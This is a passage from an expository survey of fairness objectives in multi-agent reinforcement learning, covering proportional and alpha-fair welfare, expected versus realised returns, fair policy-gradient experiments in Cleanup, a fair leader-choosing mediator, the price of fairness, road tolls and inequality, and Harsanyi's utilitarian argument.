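| Proportional fairness | no | no | yes | yes |
| Alpha-fairness, other α above 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Exponential | yes | yes, unless p changes too | yes | no |

Maximizing the total utility and maximizing the product of utilities give different values of p in the earlier bandit example from *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, where the team chooses the first arm with probability p. The total is highest at p = 1, which leaves agent 3 with nothing. The product of the three utilities is p^2(1 - p), which is highest at p = 2/3.

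Doubling agent 3's payoffs makes the total 2 for every p, so maximising the total no longer favours either arm. It also doubles the product for every p, so the product is still largest at p = 2/3.

Suppose instead that agent 3 gets an extra 1 whichever arm the team chooses. The total is still highest at p = 1, and so is the product, which becomes p^2(2 - p). With the bonus, agent 3 counts as well off, so maximizing the product no longer gives it any share of the choices.

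Rescaling an agent's utility does not change which solution maximizes the product, but this does not fully solve the problem of a wrongly scaled loss. When c = 10, doubling agent 1's whole utility gives 20 - 2u, and the solution stays at u = 0.45. Doubling only the loss gives 10 - 2u, which moves the solution to u = 0. The product is unaffected by the scale of an agent's loss only if the designer measures the agent's zero point in the same units as the loss.

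Errors in the zero point matter at least as much. If c is 12 for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2, agent 1's loss rises from 0.45 to 1.45. If the values are swapped, agent 1's loss falls to zero. Using proportional fairness therefore means deciding what counts as having nothing, instead of how one agent's unit compares with another's.

The price of anarchy also depends on where zero is set on the loss scale. Gemp and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every loss can make the price of anarchy almost any size without changing the equilibria or which outcome is best in total. In the Nash Paradox, adding 10 to both agents' losses lowers it from about 5.3 to about 1.7.

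Another way to remove the units is to divide each agent's utility by the highest it could achieve. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) describes Kalai-Smorodinsky fairness, which maximises the lowest of these ratios. This addresses a drawback of maximin, which can impose large losses on others to help an agent that could never gain much. In Efficient but Unfair with actions from -10 to 10 and c = 100, Kalai-Smorodinsky fairness gives u of about 34, the same point that rescaling by each agent's range gave earlier.

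### Priority and equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two reasons for favouring the worse off. One is equality, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. The other is priority, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

Objectives that add up a separate term for each agent, such as proportional fairness, fit the priority view, because the value they place on an extra unit of utility for an agent depends only on that agent's own utility. Generalised Gini welfare depends on comparisons between agents, because it weights them by rank and an agent's weight changes when it overtakes another. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* calls objectives that weight people by rank "equality-minded".

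With Gini weights, a third agent can change how much agent 1 sacrifices, even if neither of the others can affect the third agent's loss. In this example, the weights are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9 from worst off to best off. If the third agent's loss is 5, agents 1 and 2 have the two lower weights, whose ratio is about 1.22, and agent 1 sacrifices nothing. If the third agent's loss is -100, they have the two higher weights, whose ratio is only about 1.09. Agent 1's loss then rises to about 91, the point at which agent 2 becomes as well off as the third agent. Under proportional fairness, agent 1 loses c/22 in both cases, because the third agent adds the same constant to the score of every outcome.

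The two views also differ on levelling down, which means making the better-off agent worse off without helping the other. Under a gap penalty with λ below 1, levelling down never raises the overall objective, but it does improve the part that measures the gap. In a sum of logarithms, it improves no part of the objective.

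## Training agents on fair objectives

A trained agent's return varies between episodes, so anyone training agents on a fair objective first has to decide which returns should be fair.

In a small, hypothetical version of Cleanup with two agents, one agent eats 10 apples in every episode while the other cleans the river and eats none. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides who does which. As in the film and ballet game, the coin toss equalises the expected returns, at 5 apples each, but not the realised returns, which the agents actually get. If the agents swapped roles halfway through each episode, each would eat 5 apples every time, which is fair in both senses.

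### Expected and realised returns

Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, shows the difference. If a planner averages each agent's return over many episodes and then multiplies the averages, the coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25. If the planner multiplies the returns within each episode and then averages the products, the coin toss scores 0, because one of the two returns is always 0.

| Arrangement | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
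|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent always eats | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss per episode | 5, 5 | 25 | 0 |
| A coin toss for each apple | 5, 5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Taking turns | 5, 5 | 25 | 25 |

In the third row, a separate coin toss decides who eats each of the 10 apples. Agent 1 eats X apples, where X has mean 5 and variance 2.5, so X(10 - X) averages 50 - 27.5 = 22.5. With n apples, the expected product is a fraction 1/n below its maximum. The choice between the two measures therefore matters most when a single random event decides a whole episode.

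The two measures can also rank outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose the only alternative to one coin toss per episode is an arrangement in which agent 1 always eats 1 apple and agent 2 always eats 4. This arrangement has a product of 4 by either measure. A planner who multiplies first prefers it to the coin toss, which has a product of 0 in every episode because one agent gets nothing. But both agents expect more apples from the coin toss and would choose it before the coin landed. A planner who averages first would also choose the coin toss, and accept the inequality in each episode.

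Recent papers disagree about whether to measure welfare using expected or realized rewards. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies its welfare function to expected returns. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that picks one of k options in each round, and it takes the geometric mean of the rewards actually received across rounds. Earlier work on this problem averaged each round's reward over the algorithm's randomness before taking the geometric mean. The 2026 paper argues that what counts is "the welfare of the actual trajectory, not its expectation". This is persuasive if, for example, each round serves a different patient, because no patient receives the average.

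*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes both approaches in earlier work on Nash welfare. It also reports that Mandal and Gan compared common fair objectives for multi-agent learning, including minimum welfare and generalised Gini welfare, and found that only Nash welfare satisfied all of their axioms. This is a reason to prefer the product to the other objectives.

Expected returns are more practical to use because many training methods already include a critic, a network that estimates an agent's expected return, and a fair objective can use its output directly. A planner who cares about realised returns also needs a record of who has received what. In the table, the agents must remember who ate last if they take turns, but they need no memory if they toss a coin for each apple. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that the fairest action generally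 depends on the rewards so far, and it gives its critic a running total for each objective. That argument is strongest for realised returns, although the paper's own objective uses expected ones.

The objective in Xu and colleagues falls between the two. It takes the logarithm of each agent's expected return from a given starting state, adds these up, and then averages over starting states. If the agents toss a coin after the episode begins to decide who eats, the result counts as fair under this objective, because each agent expects 5 apples at the start. If their starting positions decide who eats, the result counts as very unfair, even when each agent is equally likely to get the better position.

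### How much altruism cooperation needs

Xu and colleagues let each agent put extra weight on its own payoff. Agent i maximises

log(own payoff) + s × (sum of the logs of the others' payoffs)

where s is the altruism level. At s = 0 the agent is selfish. At s = 1 every agent maximises the same proportional-fairness objective.

In a social dilemma with the four rewards T, R, P and S defined earlier, this gives a threshold for cooperation. If both agents cooperate, each scores (1 + s) log R. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets T and leaves the other with S, so it scores log T + s log S. Defecting does not pay if

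(1 + s) log R ≥ log T + s log S

which rearranges to

s ≥ (log T - log R) / (log R - log S)

For T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is log(4/3) / log 3, or about 0.26. Without the logarithms, the condition would be 3(1 + s) ≥ 4 + s, and the threshold would be 0.5.

The logarithms lower the threshold because they measure proportional changes. The defector's payoff rises by a third, from 3 to 4, while the victim's falls by two-thirds, from 3 to 1. The threshold falls for any positive payoffs with T above R and R above S, because a logarithm shrinks a step up from R relative to an equal step down.

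The same formula applies to the game of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome. In a Stag Hunt, T is no higher than R, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the threshold is 0. Xu and colleagues also prove that the threshold is never above 1, because TS is always below R^2. This follows from the definition of a social dilemma, which requires 2R > T + S, and the fact that the product of two positive numbers is at most the square of their average. Mutual cooperation therefore has a higher product of payoffs than one agent exploiting the other.

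A lower threshold doesn't necessarily make cooperation easier to reach, because mutual defection may remain an equilibrium. With the payoffs above and no logarithms, an agent facing a defector scores 2(1 + s) by defecting and 1 + 4s by cooperating. Once s passes 0.5, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. With logarithms, the same agent scores (1 + s) log 2 by defecting and s log 4 by cooperating, so defecting is better for every s below 1. When s is between 0.26 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the fair version of the game, and learning could settle on mutual defection.

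The threshold also depends on where the payoff scale places zero. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged but raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.44. Xu and colleagues' general definition avoids this by first subtracting the lowest payoff in the game. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is S, which becomes 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any positive altruism would sustain cooperation. Their theorem instead assumes that all payoffs are positive and subtracts nothing.

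In Efficient but Unfair, altruism has a different effect. Nobody needs to cooperate there, and the danger is that agent 1 gives up too much. With utilities of c - u and c + 1.1u, agent 1 maximises

ln(c - u) + s ln(c + 1.1u)

If s is below 1/1.1, or about 0.91, agent 1 sacrifices nothing. Above that, its loss is

u = c(1.1s - 1) / (1.1(1 + s))

For c = 10, this is 0.21 at s = 0.95 and 0.45 at s = 1. The value at s = 1 is the proportionally fair solution from the previous section. Without the logarithms, the threshold is the same, but agent 1's loss grows without limit above it.

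### A policy gradient for proportional fairness

In a game with many steps, each agent improves its policy by estimating how a small change to that policy would affect its objective. This estimate is called a policy gradient. Xu and colleagues derive one for the logarithmic objective.

Because the slope of log V is the slope of V divided by V, the effect of agent i's policy on the logarithm of agent j's expected return V_j is its effect on V_j divided by V_j. The effect on V_j itself can be found from the Bellman equation, which splits an expected return into the immediate reward and the discounted expected return from the next state. Differentiating this equation gives a similar one for the slope, with an immediate part and a discounted future part. Because the discount factor is below 1, this new equation has exactly one solution, the discounted sum of the immediate parts over the episode.

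The result is a score for every action that agent i takes:

Q_i / V_i + s × (sum of Q_j / V_j over the other agents j)

Here Q_j is agent j's expected return from the current step onwards, given the action, and V_j is its expected return at the start of the episode. Training makes actions with high scores more likely. In practice, the algorithm replaces Q_j with the advantage, which is how much better the action is for agent j than the policy's average action in that state. This makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average.

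Dividing by V_j makes low earners count for more. Suppose agent i expects 20 apples and agent j expects 2. At s = 1, an extra apple for agent j counts ten times as much as one for agent i. Even at s = 0.2 it counts twice as much, so agent i would give up an apple if agent j gained more than half of one. Without the logarithms, agent i would give up an apple at the same s only if agent j gained more than five.

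The weights change as the agents learn. In Efficient but Unfair with c = 10 and s = 1, x_1 at first grows at 0.02x_1, a tenth of its rate under the plain total. As agent 1 loses more and agent 2 gains more, agent 1's weight increases relative to agent 2's, and x_1 stops growing at about 0.67.

A weakness of the method is that it gives a very large weight to any agent whose expected return is close to zero, and early in Cleanup several agents may be in that position. The weights also come from critics that are still learning, so if a critic estimates a return of 0.1 when the true value is 1, that agent's weight is ten times too large.

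### Seven agents in Cleanup

In Cleanup, Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms based on this gradient. Fair MAA2C applies the gradient directly. Fair MAPPO uses the same fair advantage in PPO, which limits the size of each update.

Each of the seven agents had its own networks, started in a random place, and saw an 11 × 11 window around its position. Xu and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps so that starting positions would matter, because an agent that starts near the apples has an advantage over one that starts near the river. The agents all had the same abilities and earned the same reward per apple. They differed only in their networks and starting positions, although Xu and colleagues describe the group as heterogeneous.

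In the main comparison, the altruism level was 1, so all seven agents shared one objective. By the end of training, the group trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode, or about 17 per agent, and the agents' shares were similar. The group trained on total welfare levelled off near 40 apples. Only two of its agents harvested, and its Gini index was near 0.8. The index would have been 0.71 if those two had shared the apples equally, so the higher value suggests that one ate about four times as many as the other.

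The group trained on the fair objective achieved higher total welfare than the group trained to maximise it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a learning problem: a shared reward credits agents for one another's apples, so the agents get stuck in specialised roles that serve the group badly. They argue that the fair objective reduces the weight of other agents' rewards by dividing by expected returns, and that an imbalance encourages the agents to explore further.

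Only part of this explanation follows from the mathematics. At an altruism level of 1, an agent's own rewards get no special weight. If all seven agents expect the same return, then in each agent's score the other six agents' rewards together get six times as much weight as its own. Dividing by expected returns does help an agent that earns little, because the few apples it collects then get a large weight in its training. This could help an agent learn to harvest when it otherwise never would.

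Tests with different altruism levels support the idea that shared rewards make learning harder. Xu and colleagues tried levels from 0.2 to 1, giving every agent in a group the same level. With Fair MAPPO, the group at 0.7 ate the most apples. The fully cooperative group, at 1, did worst on both apples and equality. The group at 0.2 also ate less, which Xu and colleagues attribute to agents being too selfish to coordinate their cleaning. The Gini index was between 0.05 and 0.2 in every group. Fair MAA2C was much less stable, with several steep drops during training. It did best on both measures at 0.5.

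If agents learn better when they give more weight to their own rewards, the agents trained on total welfare might also have improved at a level of 0.7. The comparison between the two objectives covers only a level of 1, where shared credit is most confusing, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 40 and 120 apples came from fairness and how much from easier learning.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that the algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and that putting the fair advantage into PPO breaks the assumptions behind PPO's usual guarantee. They add that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity. Sharing is easier when apples are plentiful, so a fair group might do less well if they were scarcer. They recommend testing against stronger utilitarian algorithms, which their next paper did.

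### Alpha-fair learning with guarantees

In June 2026, the same four researchers released *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, which extends the approach to the whole alpha-fair family. All the agents share one objective, so the altruism level is always 1. The method divides each agent's advantage by (0.1 + V_j)^α. The 0.1 keeps the weights finite when an agent's expected return, V_j, is zero.

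The method builds on heterogeneous-agent trust region learning, in which agents update their policies one at a time in a random order. Each agent accounts for the changes that earlier agents have made, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from its current policy. The paper introduces two practical algorithms. Alpha-fair HATRPO strictly limits how far each policy can move, while alpha-fair HAPPO uses a simpler clipping rule like PPO's.

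The theory guarantees that the fair objective never gets worse. The proof first shows that the improvement from any change in the joint policy is at least an estimated gain minus a penalty for the size of the change. It then splits this lower bound into one term per agent. An agent can make its own term zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so an agent that maximises its term never makes it negative. The lower bound is the sum of these terms, so it is never negative either.

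The objective is also bounded, so its value converges. Any joint policy that the process approaches is a Nash equilibrium of the shared objective, but it may not be the best one. For example, if the river in Cleanup were so dirty that one cleaner could not get the apples growing again, an outcome in which hardly anyone cleans could also be an equilibrium.

The guarantee also relies on strong assumptions. Rewards must be positive and bounded, which rules out games with fines. Every agent must see the full state of the environment, and each advantage must be calculated exactly. The practical algorithms use neural-network estimates and replace the penalty with a limit or clipping, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

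The experiments used Cleanup and Harvest with 500-step episodes and α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The baselines were ordinary HATRPO and HAPPO, both trained on the total reward, and Fair MAPPO with an altruism level of 1.

In Harvest, every algorithm learned to make the apples last until the end of the episode. The alpha-fair algorithms seemed to collect slightly more apples than their utilitarian versions and had a lower Gini index. Higher values of α generally gave more equal outcomes, except for HAPPO at α = 1.5. Fair MAPPO matched alpha-fair HATRPO in both apples collected and Gini index. It collected more apples than alpha-fair HAPPO but shared them less equally.

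In Cleanup, higher values of α again made outcomes more equal, but the alpha-fair algorithms collected barely more apples than the utilitarian ones. Fair MAPPO seemed to do better than the new algorithms, although it has no comparable guarantee.

The fair objective's earlier threefold advantage in Cleanup almost disappeared against stronger utilitarian algorithms. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they also differ in other ways, including episode length. Still, the earlier utilitarian agents had most likely learned badly, and the fair objective's more dependable benefit is probably greater equality.

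Larger values of α made training less stable. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* reports that performance fell significantly when α was above 1, and that HAPPO had sharp drops in performance in Cleanup at α = 1.5. The weights on each agent's advantage help explain why. If one agent's expected return is 0 and another's is 10, the first agent's advantage counts about 10 times as much at α = 0.5, 101 times as much at α = 1, and over 1,000 times as much at α = 1.5. The whole group's training then depends on the agent that has learned the least, which may just be exploring badly. Smaller updates only partly reduce the instability.

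The penalty in the theory also grows with α. With the constant at 0.1 and advantages of the same size, it is 10 to 30 times larger at α = 1.5 than at α = 0.5. The theory can therefore guarantee safety only for much smaller updates as the objective becomes fairer.

Some of the differences in results between values of α may come from tuning. In Cleanup, the limit on HATRPO's updates was ten times tighter at α = 1.5 than at the other values, and HAPPO's clipping range was twice as wide at α = 0.5. In Harvest, HAPPO's policies had a higher learning rate when α was 1 or more. Tuning each version separately gives each a fair chance but makes the effect of α harder to isolate.

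Neither paper reports the number of random seeds. The shaded bands on their graphs show the range within a moving window, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. This matters in Cleanup, where small early differences can decide which agents become cleaners.

### Choosing which agents to keep

Researchers usually train many versions of a method and keep the best one, so the measure they use to choose is also an objective. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows how much that measure can matter. It compares learners that use other agents' true rewards with its own methods, which don't need to observe those rewards.

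In Cleanup with five agents, the learner chosen by collective return was trained on the true reward, and its group collected 1,405 apples. The learner chosen by Nash welfare used one of the paper's methods, and its group collected 1,353. The totals differ by less than 4 per cent, but Nash welfare was 65 in the first group and 270 in the second. Nash welfare is a geometric mean here, and an equal split of 1,353 apples would give each agent about 271, so the second group shared its apples almost equally.

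Nash welfare is also an imperfect guide. When it was used in the paper to choose among settings of the same true-reward method, the selected setting produced 1,710 apples on new random seeds, more than the 1,405 from the setting chosen by collective return, but one agent still got nothing. The totals varied a lot between seeds, with reported spreads of 499 and 316 apples, so the difference between them may not be reliable.

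Nash welfare is the product of the agents' returns, so a single zero would make the whole product zero. The paper adds 5 to each return before multiplying, so a group can score well even if one agent gets nothing. The paper therefore reports Nash welfare together with collective return and the lowest agent's return.

### Adjusting a trained policy

It may also be possible to make a policy fairer without retraining it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* starts with a policy that maximises total reward, then trains a separate critic on recordings of that policy to estimate how much each action would improve generalised Gini welfare. When the policy is in use, the method multiplies each action's probability by a factor based on the critic's score, making fairer actions more likely.

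The approach is useful when one policy has to serve clients with different ideas of fairness, or when the rules change after training. The reward must have a separate part for each interest, and those parts must be observable while the policy is running. The paper tests the approach on single policies with several objectives, so the results may not carry over to groups of separate agents.

Multiplying probabilities also limits how much the method can change a policy. An action that the original policy never takes has a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever the critic's score. If training on the total reward has taught an agent in Cleanup never to leave the river, this kind of adjustment cannot get it to the apples.

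### Selfish agents and a fair mediator

All the methods above require changing the agents' objectives or how they choose actions. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi leave the agents selfish and give the fair objective to a mediator, a separate learner whose main power is to decide which agent leads at each stage. Their film and ballet game, described earlier, shows why this can be enough. The leader gets the better payoff, so a selfish agent has a reason to act in ways that make the mediator more likely to choose it as leader again.

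The mediator in the experiments tries to maximise the lowest expected return among the agents. It also keeps a running total of what each agent has earned, which lets it reward a leader that has treated others fairly with later leadership. At the last stage there is no later leadership to offer, so the mediator can instead threaten to move rewards between agents at the end of the episode. It moves nothing if the leader behaves well.

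One of the test games is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the followers copy the leader. The game lasts four steps. With two players, if the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader defects, it gets 3 and the follower gets -2.

| Who leads | What leaders do | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player every time | Defect | 12 | -8 |
| The players alternate | Defect | 2 | 2 |
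| The players alternate | Cooperate | 6 | 6 |

Alternating leaders makes the outcome equal but isn't enough to make it good. The last leader gains 1 by defecting and has no later payoff to lose. The leader before it therefore gains nothing by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared their full method with five alternatives: a fixed leader, alternating leaders, a vote among the agents, and two weaker versions of the mediator, one without incentives for fair behaviour and one without the threat at the end. They tested groups of two and four agents and ran each experiment five times.

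The full method reached the best possible minimum return in Chicken and came close to it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the mediator must order the leaders correctly and motivate them all. Alternating leaders helped in Chicken but fell short of the best result. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader. The mediator without the final threat came closest to the full method, but leaders sometimes defected at the end.

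The second set of tests used a grid world in which agents collect resources together. The leader decides which resource to collect and needs help from at least one follower. Unfair resources give 5 to the leader who prefers them and 1 to the other agent, while the fair resource gives 4 to each. In the easier setting, only one kind of unfair resource was present, so the mediator could get a fair result by never choosing the agent that preferred it. Even the weaker mediators learned this with two agents, though more slowly, but they struggled with four. In the harder setting, every agent preferred some unfair resource, and only the full method consistently got leaders to collect the fair one.

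Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also prove that the agents reach an optimally fair equilibrium if the agents and the mediator know exactly how the game works, leading is always an advantage in the long run, and each agent has a single best action for getting chosen again. Throughout the paper, followers respond to the leader in a fixed, short-sighted way that everyone knows in advance, so a follower never refuses a bad deal now to get a better one later.

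The choice of leader would not affect the outcome in Efficient but Unfair. Agent 1's best action is 0 whoever moves first, so two selfish agents would both end at zero loss, which is already the best outcome for the worse-off agent.

In all these test games, the fair choice also produces the larger total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is worth 3 per step to the two players together, and defection is worth 1. In Chicken, the fair action is worth 12 and the unfair ones 9, and in the grid world the fair resource is worth 8 and the unfair ones 6. A planner who cared only about total welfare would want the same behaviour from the leaders, so these experiments don't show what the mediator would do if protecting the worst-off agent lowered the total.

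## What fairness costs, and the case for total welfare

Protecting the worst-off agent often lowers the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proposed a way to measure the reduction:

price of fairness = (best total utility - total utility of the fair outcome) / best total utility

A price of fairness of 0 means the fair outcome also has the highest total welfare, and a price of 0.25 means its total is a quarter below the highest possible.

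### How large the price can be

Bertsimas and colleagues derived upper limits for two kinds of fairness. For n agents, the price of proportional fairness is at most

1 - (2√n - 1)/n

and the price of max-min fairness, which raises the lowest utility first, is at most

1 - 4n/(n + 1)^2

In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), Cao, Ding and Granot later found the exact worst case for proportional fairness. It matches the first formula when n is a perfect square and is slightly lower otherwise.

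| Agents | Proportional fairness, 2011 limit | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

These figures depend on several assumptions. Utilities are bounded and never negative. Any average of two attainable outcomes is also attainable, which is true when a planner can randomise and counts expected utilities. The highest utility the planner could give an agent is the same for every agent.

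The three-agent, two-arm example in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* is a worst case for both proportional and max-min fairness. The highest possible total welfare is 2. Proportional fairness gives about 1.67, a loss of one sixth, and max-min fairness gives 1.5, a loss of one quarter.

The paper's own rule, which gives each agent an equal share of the decision, loses the same fraction of the maximum total utility as proportional fairness here. It guarantees each of N agents at least 1/N of the highest utility that agent could get, so the fraction lost cannot exceed 1 - 1/N. The paper reports that the rule lost very little total utility in its experiments.

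The worst-case price of fairness rises with the number of agents because larger groups can differ more in how efficiently they turn resources into utility. Suppose 100 agents share a budget of 1. Ten of them need only 0.1 of the budget each to reach a utility of 1, and each of the other 90 needs all of it. Giving the whole budget to the first ten produces the best total, 10. Proportional fairness gives every agent a hundredth of the budget, so the first ten get a utility of 0.1 each and the others get 0.01. The total is 1.9, so the price of fairness is 81 per cent of the best total.

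The actual price of fairness can be much lower. Cao and colleagues cite work by Dickerson and others that found a small price in a standard model of kidney exchange. They also cite a study of the US heart transplant system in which the price was lower for proportional fairness than for max-min fairness.

The assumption of equal maximum utilities is harmless if utilities only express each agent's preferences. But Cao and colleagues point out that it fails when the units mean something, such as years of healthy life or minutes of delay. With n agents and unequal maximums, the price of proportional fairness can come arbitrarily close to 1 - 1/n, or 50 per cent for two agents. It is highest when one agent could gain far more than all the others. Rescaling the utilities to equalise the maximums would avoid this, but the planner would then be measuring the loss in a different total.

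### The price in Efficient but Unfair

None of these limits applies to Efficient but Unfair as Gemp and colleagues wrote it. Its best total utility is infinite, so the share lost to fairness is undefined.

Limiting both actions to between -10 and 10 makes the price of fairness finite. Let each agent's utility be 100 minus its loss, so that neither utility can be negative. The total utility is 200 at the selfish equilibrium, and the best total is 210, at u = 100. Proportional fairness gives u = 4.5 and a total of about 200.5, a price of 4.5 per cent. Minimising the largest loss gives u = 0 and a price of 4.8 per cent. Both prices are well below 26 per cent, the worst case under Cao and colleagues' formula for two agents with these maximum utilities, 100 and 210.

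These prices look small because each agent starts with a utility of 100 that is not at risk in any of the outcomes compared. If the planner counts only improvements on the selfish equilibrium, the largest possible improvement is 10, the proportionally fair outcome gives an improvement of 0.45, and the price of fairness is 95 per cent. The actions and losses are the same in both calculations. Like the price of anarchy, the price of fairness depends on which utility level is counted as zero, so a reported percentage means little unless that level is also reported.

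Fairness reduces total welfare less in the version with diminishing benefits, where the best total is finite even without limits on the actions. Moving from the plain total to proportional fairness with c = 10 lowers agent 1's loss from 2 to about 1.16, and the group keeps 89 per cent of its improvement over the selfish equilibrium. The group gives up little because the last part of agent 1's loss under the plain total benefits agent 2 only slightly more than it hurts agent 1.

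### When fair learners collect more

The price of fairness cannot be negative, because no outcome can have a higher total than the best total. Yet in Xu and colleagues' first Cleanup experiment, agents trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode, while those trained on total welfare ate about 40. Using 40 as the best total in the formula gives a price of -200 per cent.

The formula compares the best outcomes under each objective, but the experiment compares what the agents had learned by the end of training. The 120 apples show that the best total is at least 120, so the agents trained on total welfare reached at most a third of it.

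Suppose the best total is 150 apples and the best fair outcome has 140, so that requiring fairness lowers the best possible total by 10. The agents trained on the total collect 40 apples, 110 below their optimum, and the fair agents collect 120, 20 below theirs. The fair agents collect 80 more apples even though their objective has the lower optimum.

An experiment can therefore show that a fair objective is easier to learn, but not that perfect learners could adopt it without lowering total welfare. Ease of learning may still matter more to a designer than that theoretical loss. A fair method that trains badly will also make the loss look larger than it is. To estimate the loss, a researcher should use as the baseline the highest total that any method has reached, including fair ones. Even that baseline may be too low, because nobody knows the true maximum in a game as complicated as Cleanup.

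### Tolls and inequality

Planners can also use prices to improve efficiency without changing anyone's objective. In *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects inequality among drivers with different incomes. A driver's cost is travel time multiplied by income, plus any toll. Time is weighted by income because an hour is worth more to someone who earns more. Each driver's income then falls by a small fixed fraction of this cost.

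Their main example has two roads between the same two places. The first always takes 1 unit of time, and the second takes a time equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. Without tolls, everyone takes the second road, because it is never slower, and every journey takes 1. If half the drivers switched to the first road, their journeys would still take 1, but the other drivers' journeys would take 0.5, and the average would fall to 0.75.

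A toll on the second road can produce this split. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A driver with the median income of 1 would pay 0.5 to save half a unit of time, so a toll of 0.5 sends the poorer half of drivers to the slow road and the richer half to the fast one.

| Income | Cost without toll | Cost with toll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
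| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | -0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 |

The toll makes nobody worse off, but the richer half gets the whole benefit. If drivers' incomes fall by a tenth of these costs, the Gini index of income rises from 0.333 to about 0.338. Without the toll, everyone would lose the same share of their income, so the index would not change.

Gemici and colleagues prove that this happens in every symmetric congestion game, one where all drivers share a start and destination. A richer driver can always copy a poorer driver's route, and the toll is a smaller share of the richer driver's income. Richer drivers therefore never lose a larger share of their income than poorer ones, and a cost that takes proportionally more from the poor raises the Gini index.

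The result does not hold for all traffic. If rich and poor drivers make different journeys and only the rich pay tolls, inequality across the whole population can fall, although it still rises among drivers who make the same journey.

The theorem also doesn't account for how the toll revenue is used. In the example, half the drivers pay 0.5, which raises 0.25 per driver. If the city returned that amount to every driver, the Gini index would fall to about 0.329, below its original level. Gemici and colleagues similarly suggest that spending toll revenue on public transport could reverse the effect.

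Gemici and colleagues looked for evidence in Singapore, which has high road tolls and little congestion. Tens of thousands of students aged 12 to 20 had carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds where possible. They used property prices near the students' homes to sort the students into nine wealth brackets, then compared their morning journeys to school. Students in the two poorest brackets travelled 7 and 5 minutes longer on average than the rest, and wealthier students used cars more.

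This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The data compare rich and poor students while tolls were in force, but don't cover a period before tolls. Singapore also taxes car ownership heavily, so poorer students would probably have relied more on walking and buses even without tolls.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The best-known argument for maximising total welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in the 1950s. He imagined someone choosing between outcomes for a group, with an equal chance of being any member. A rational person in that position maximises their expected utility, which is the group's total utility divided by the number of members, so they pick the outcome with the highest total.

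Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not require people to imagine not knowing their place in society. Suppose each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Justifying equal weights requires further argument, including a way to compare different people's utilities.

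In Efficient but Unfair, someone with an equal chance of being either agent is equally likely to lose u or gain 1.1u. The expected gain is 0.05u, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts the gamble however large u is. Like maximizing total welfare, Harsanyi's argument sets no limit on how much one agent can lose for the other's larger gain.

Many people would turn down a coin toss between losing 100 and gaining 110. Harsanyi could reply that utility in his sense already reflects attitudes to risk, so if they refuse, the losses in the game are not measured in utility. Rawls rejected the set-up, arguing that people who did not know their place in society would have no basis for assigning equal probabilities and would want to make the worst position as good as possible, which in this game means u = 0.

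The lottery is also imaginary. Agent 1 always has the losing role and gains nothing from the possibility that it might have been agent 2. A designer could make the lottery real by assigning the roles at random in each episode. With u fixed at 100, each agent would gain 5 per episode on average. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent's average gain would fall between about 3 and 7 in 95 per cent of cases, so both agents would almost certainly end up ahead. Harsanyi's argument is much stronger when the same agents take turns at losing.

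### Utilities that already count hardship

A second defence of total welfare is that it already favours the worse off if the designer measures utility properly. A hundred dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the utilities reflect this, taking money from the poor to give a slightly larger amount to the rich lowers the total.

Suppose the losses in Efficient but Unfair are amounts of money, each agent starts with 10, and an agent's utility is the logarithm of what it has left. Total utility is then

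ln(10 - u) + ln(10 + 1.1u)

This is the proportional-fairness objective with c = 10, and its solution is again u = 0.45. A utilitarian who thinks money has diminishing value would choose the same outcome as a planner who favours proportional fairness in money, but for different reasons.

The same point is a reason to check what the losses measure before adding a fair objective. If the losses already reflect hardship, a fair objective counts the hardship twice. In this example, taking logarithms of the two utilities a second time would lower u from 0.45 to about 0.32. A planner might still want that extra priority for the worse off, but would need a reason for it other than the diminishing value of money.

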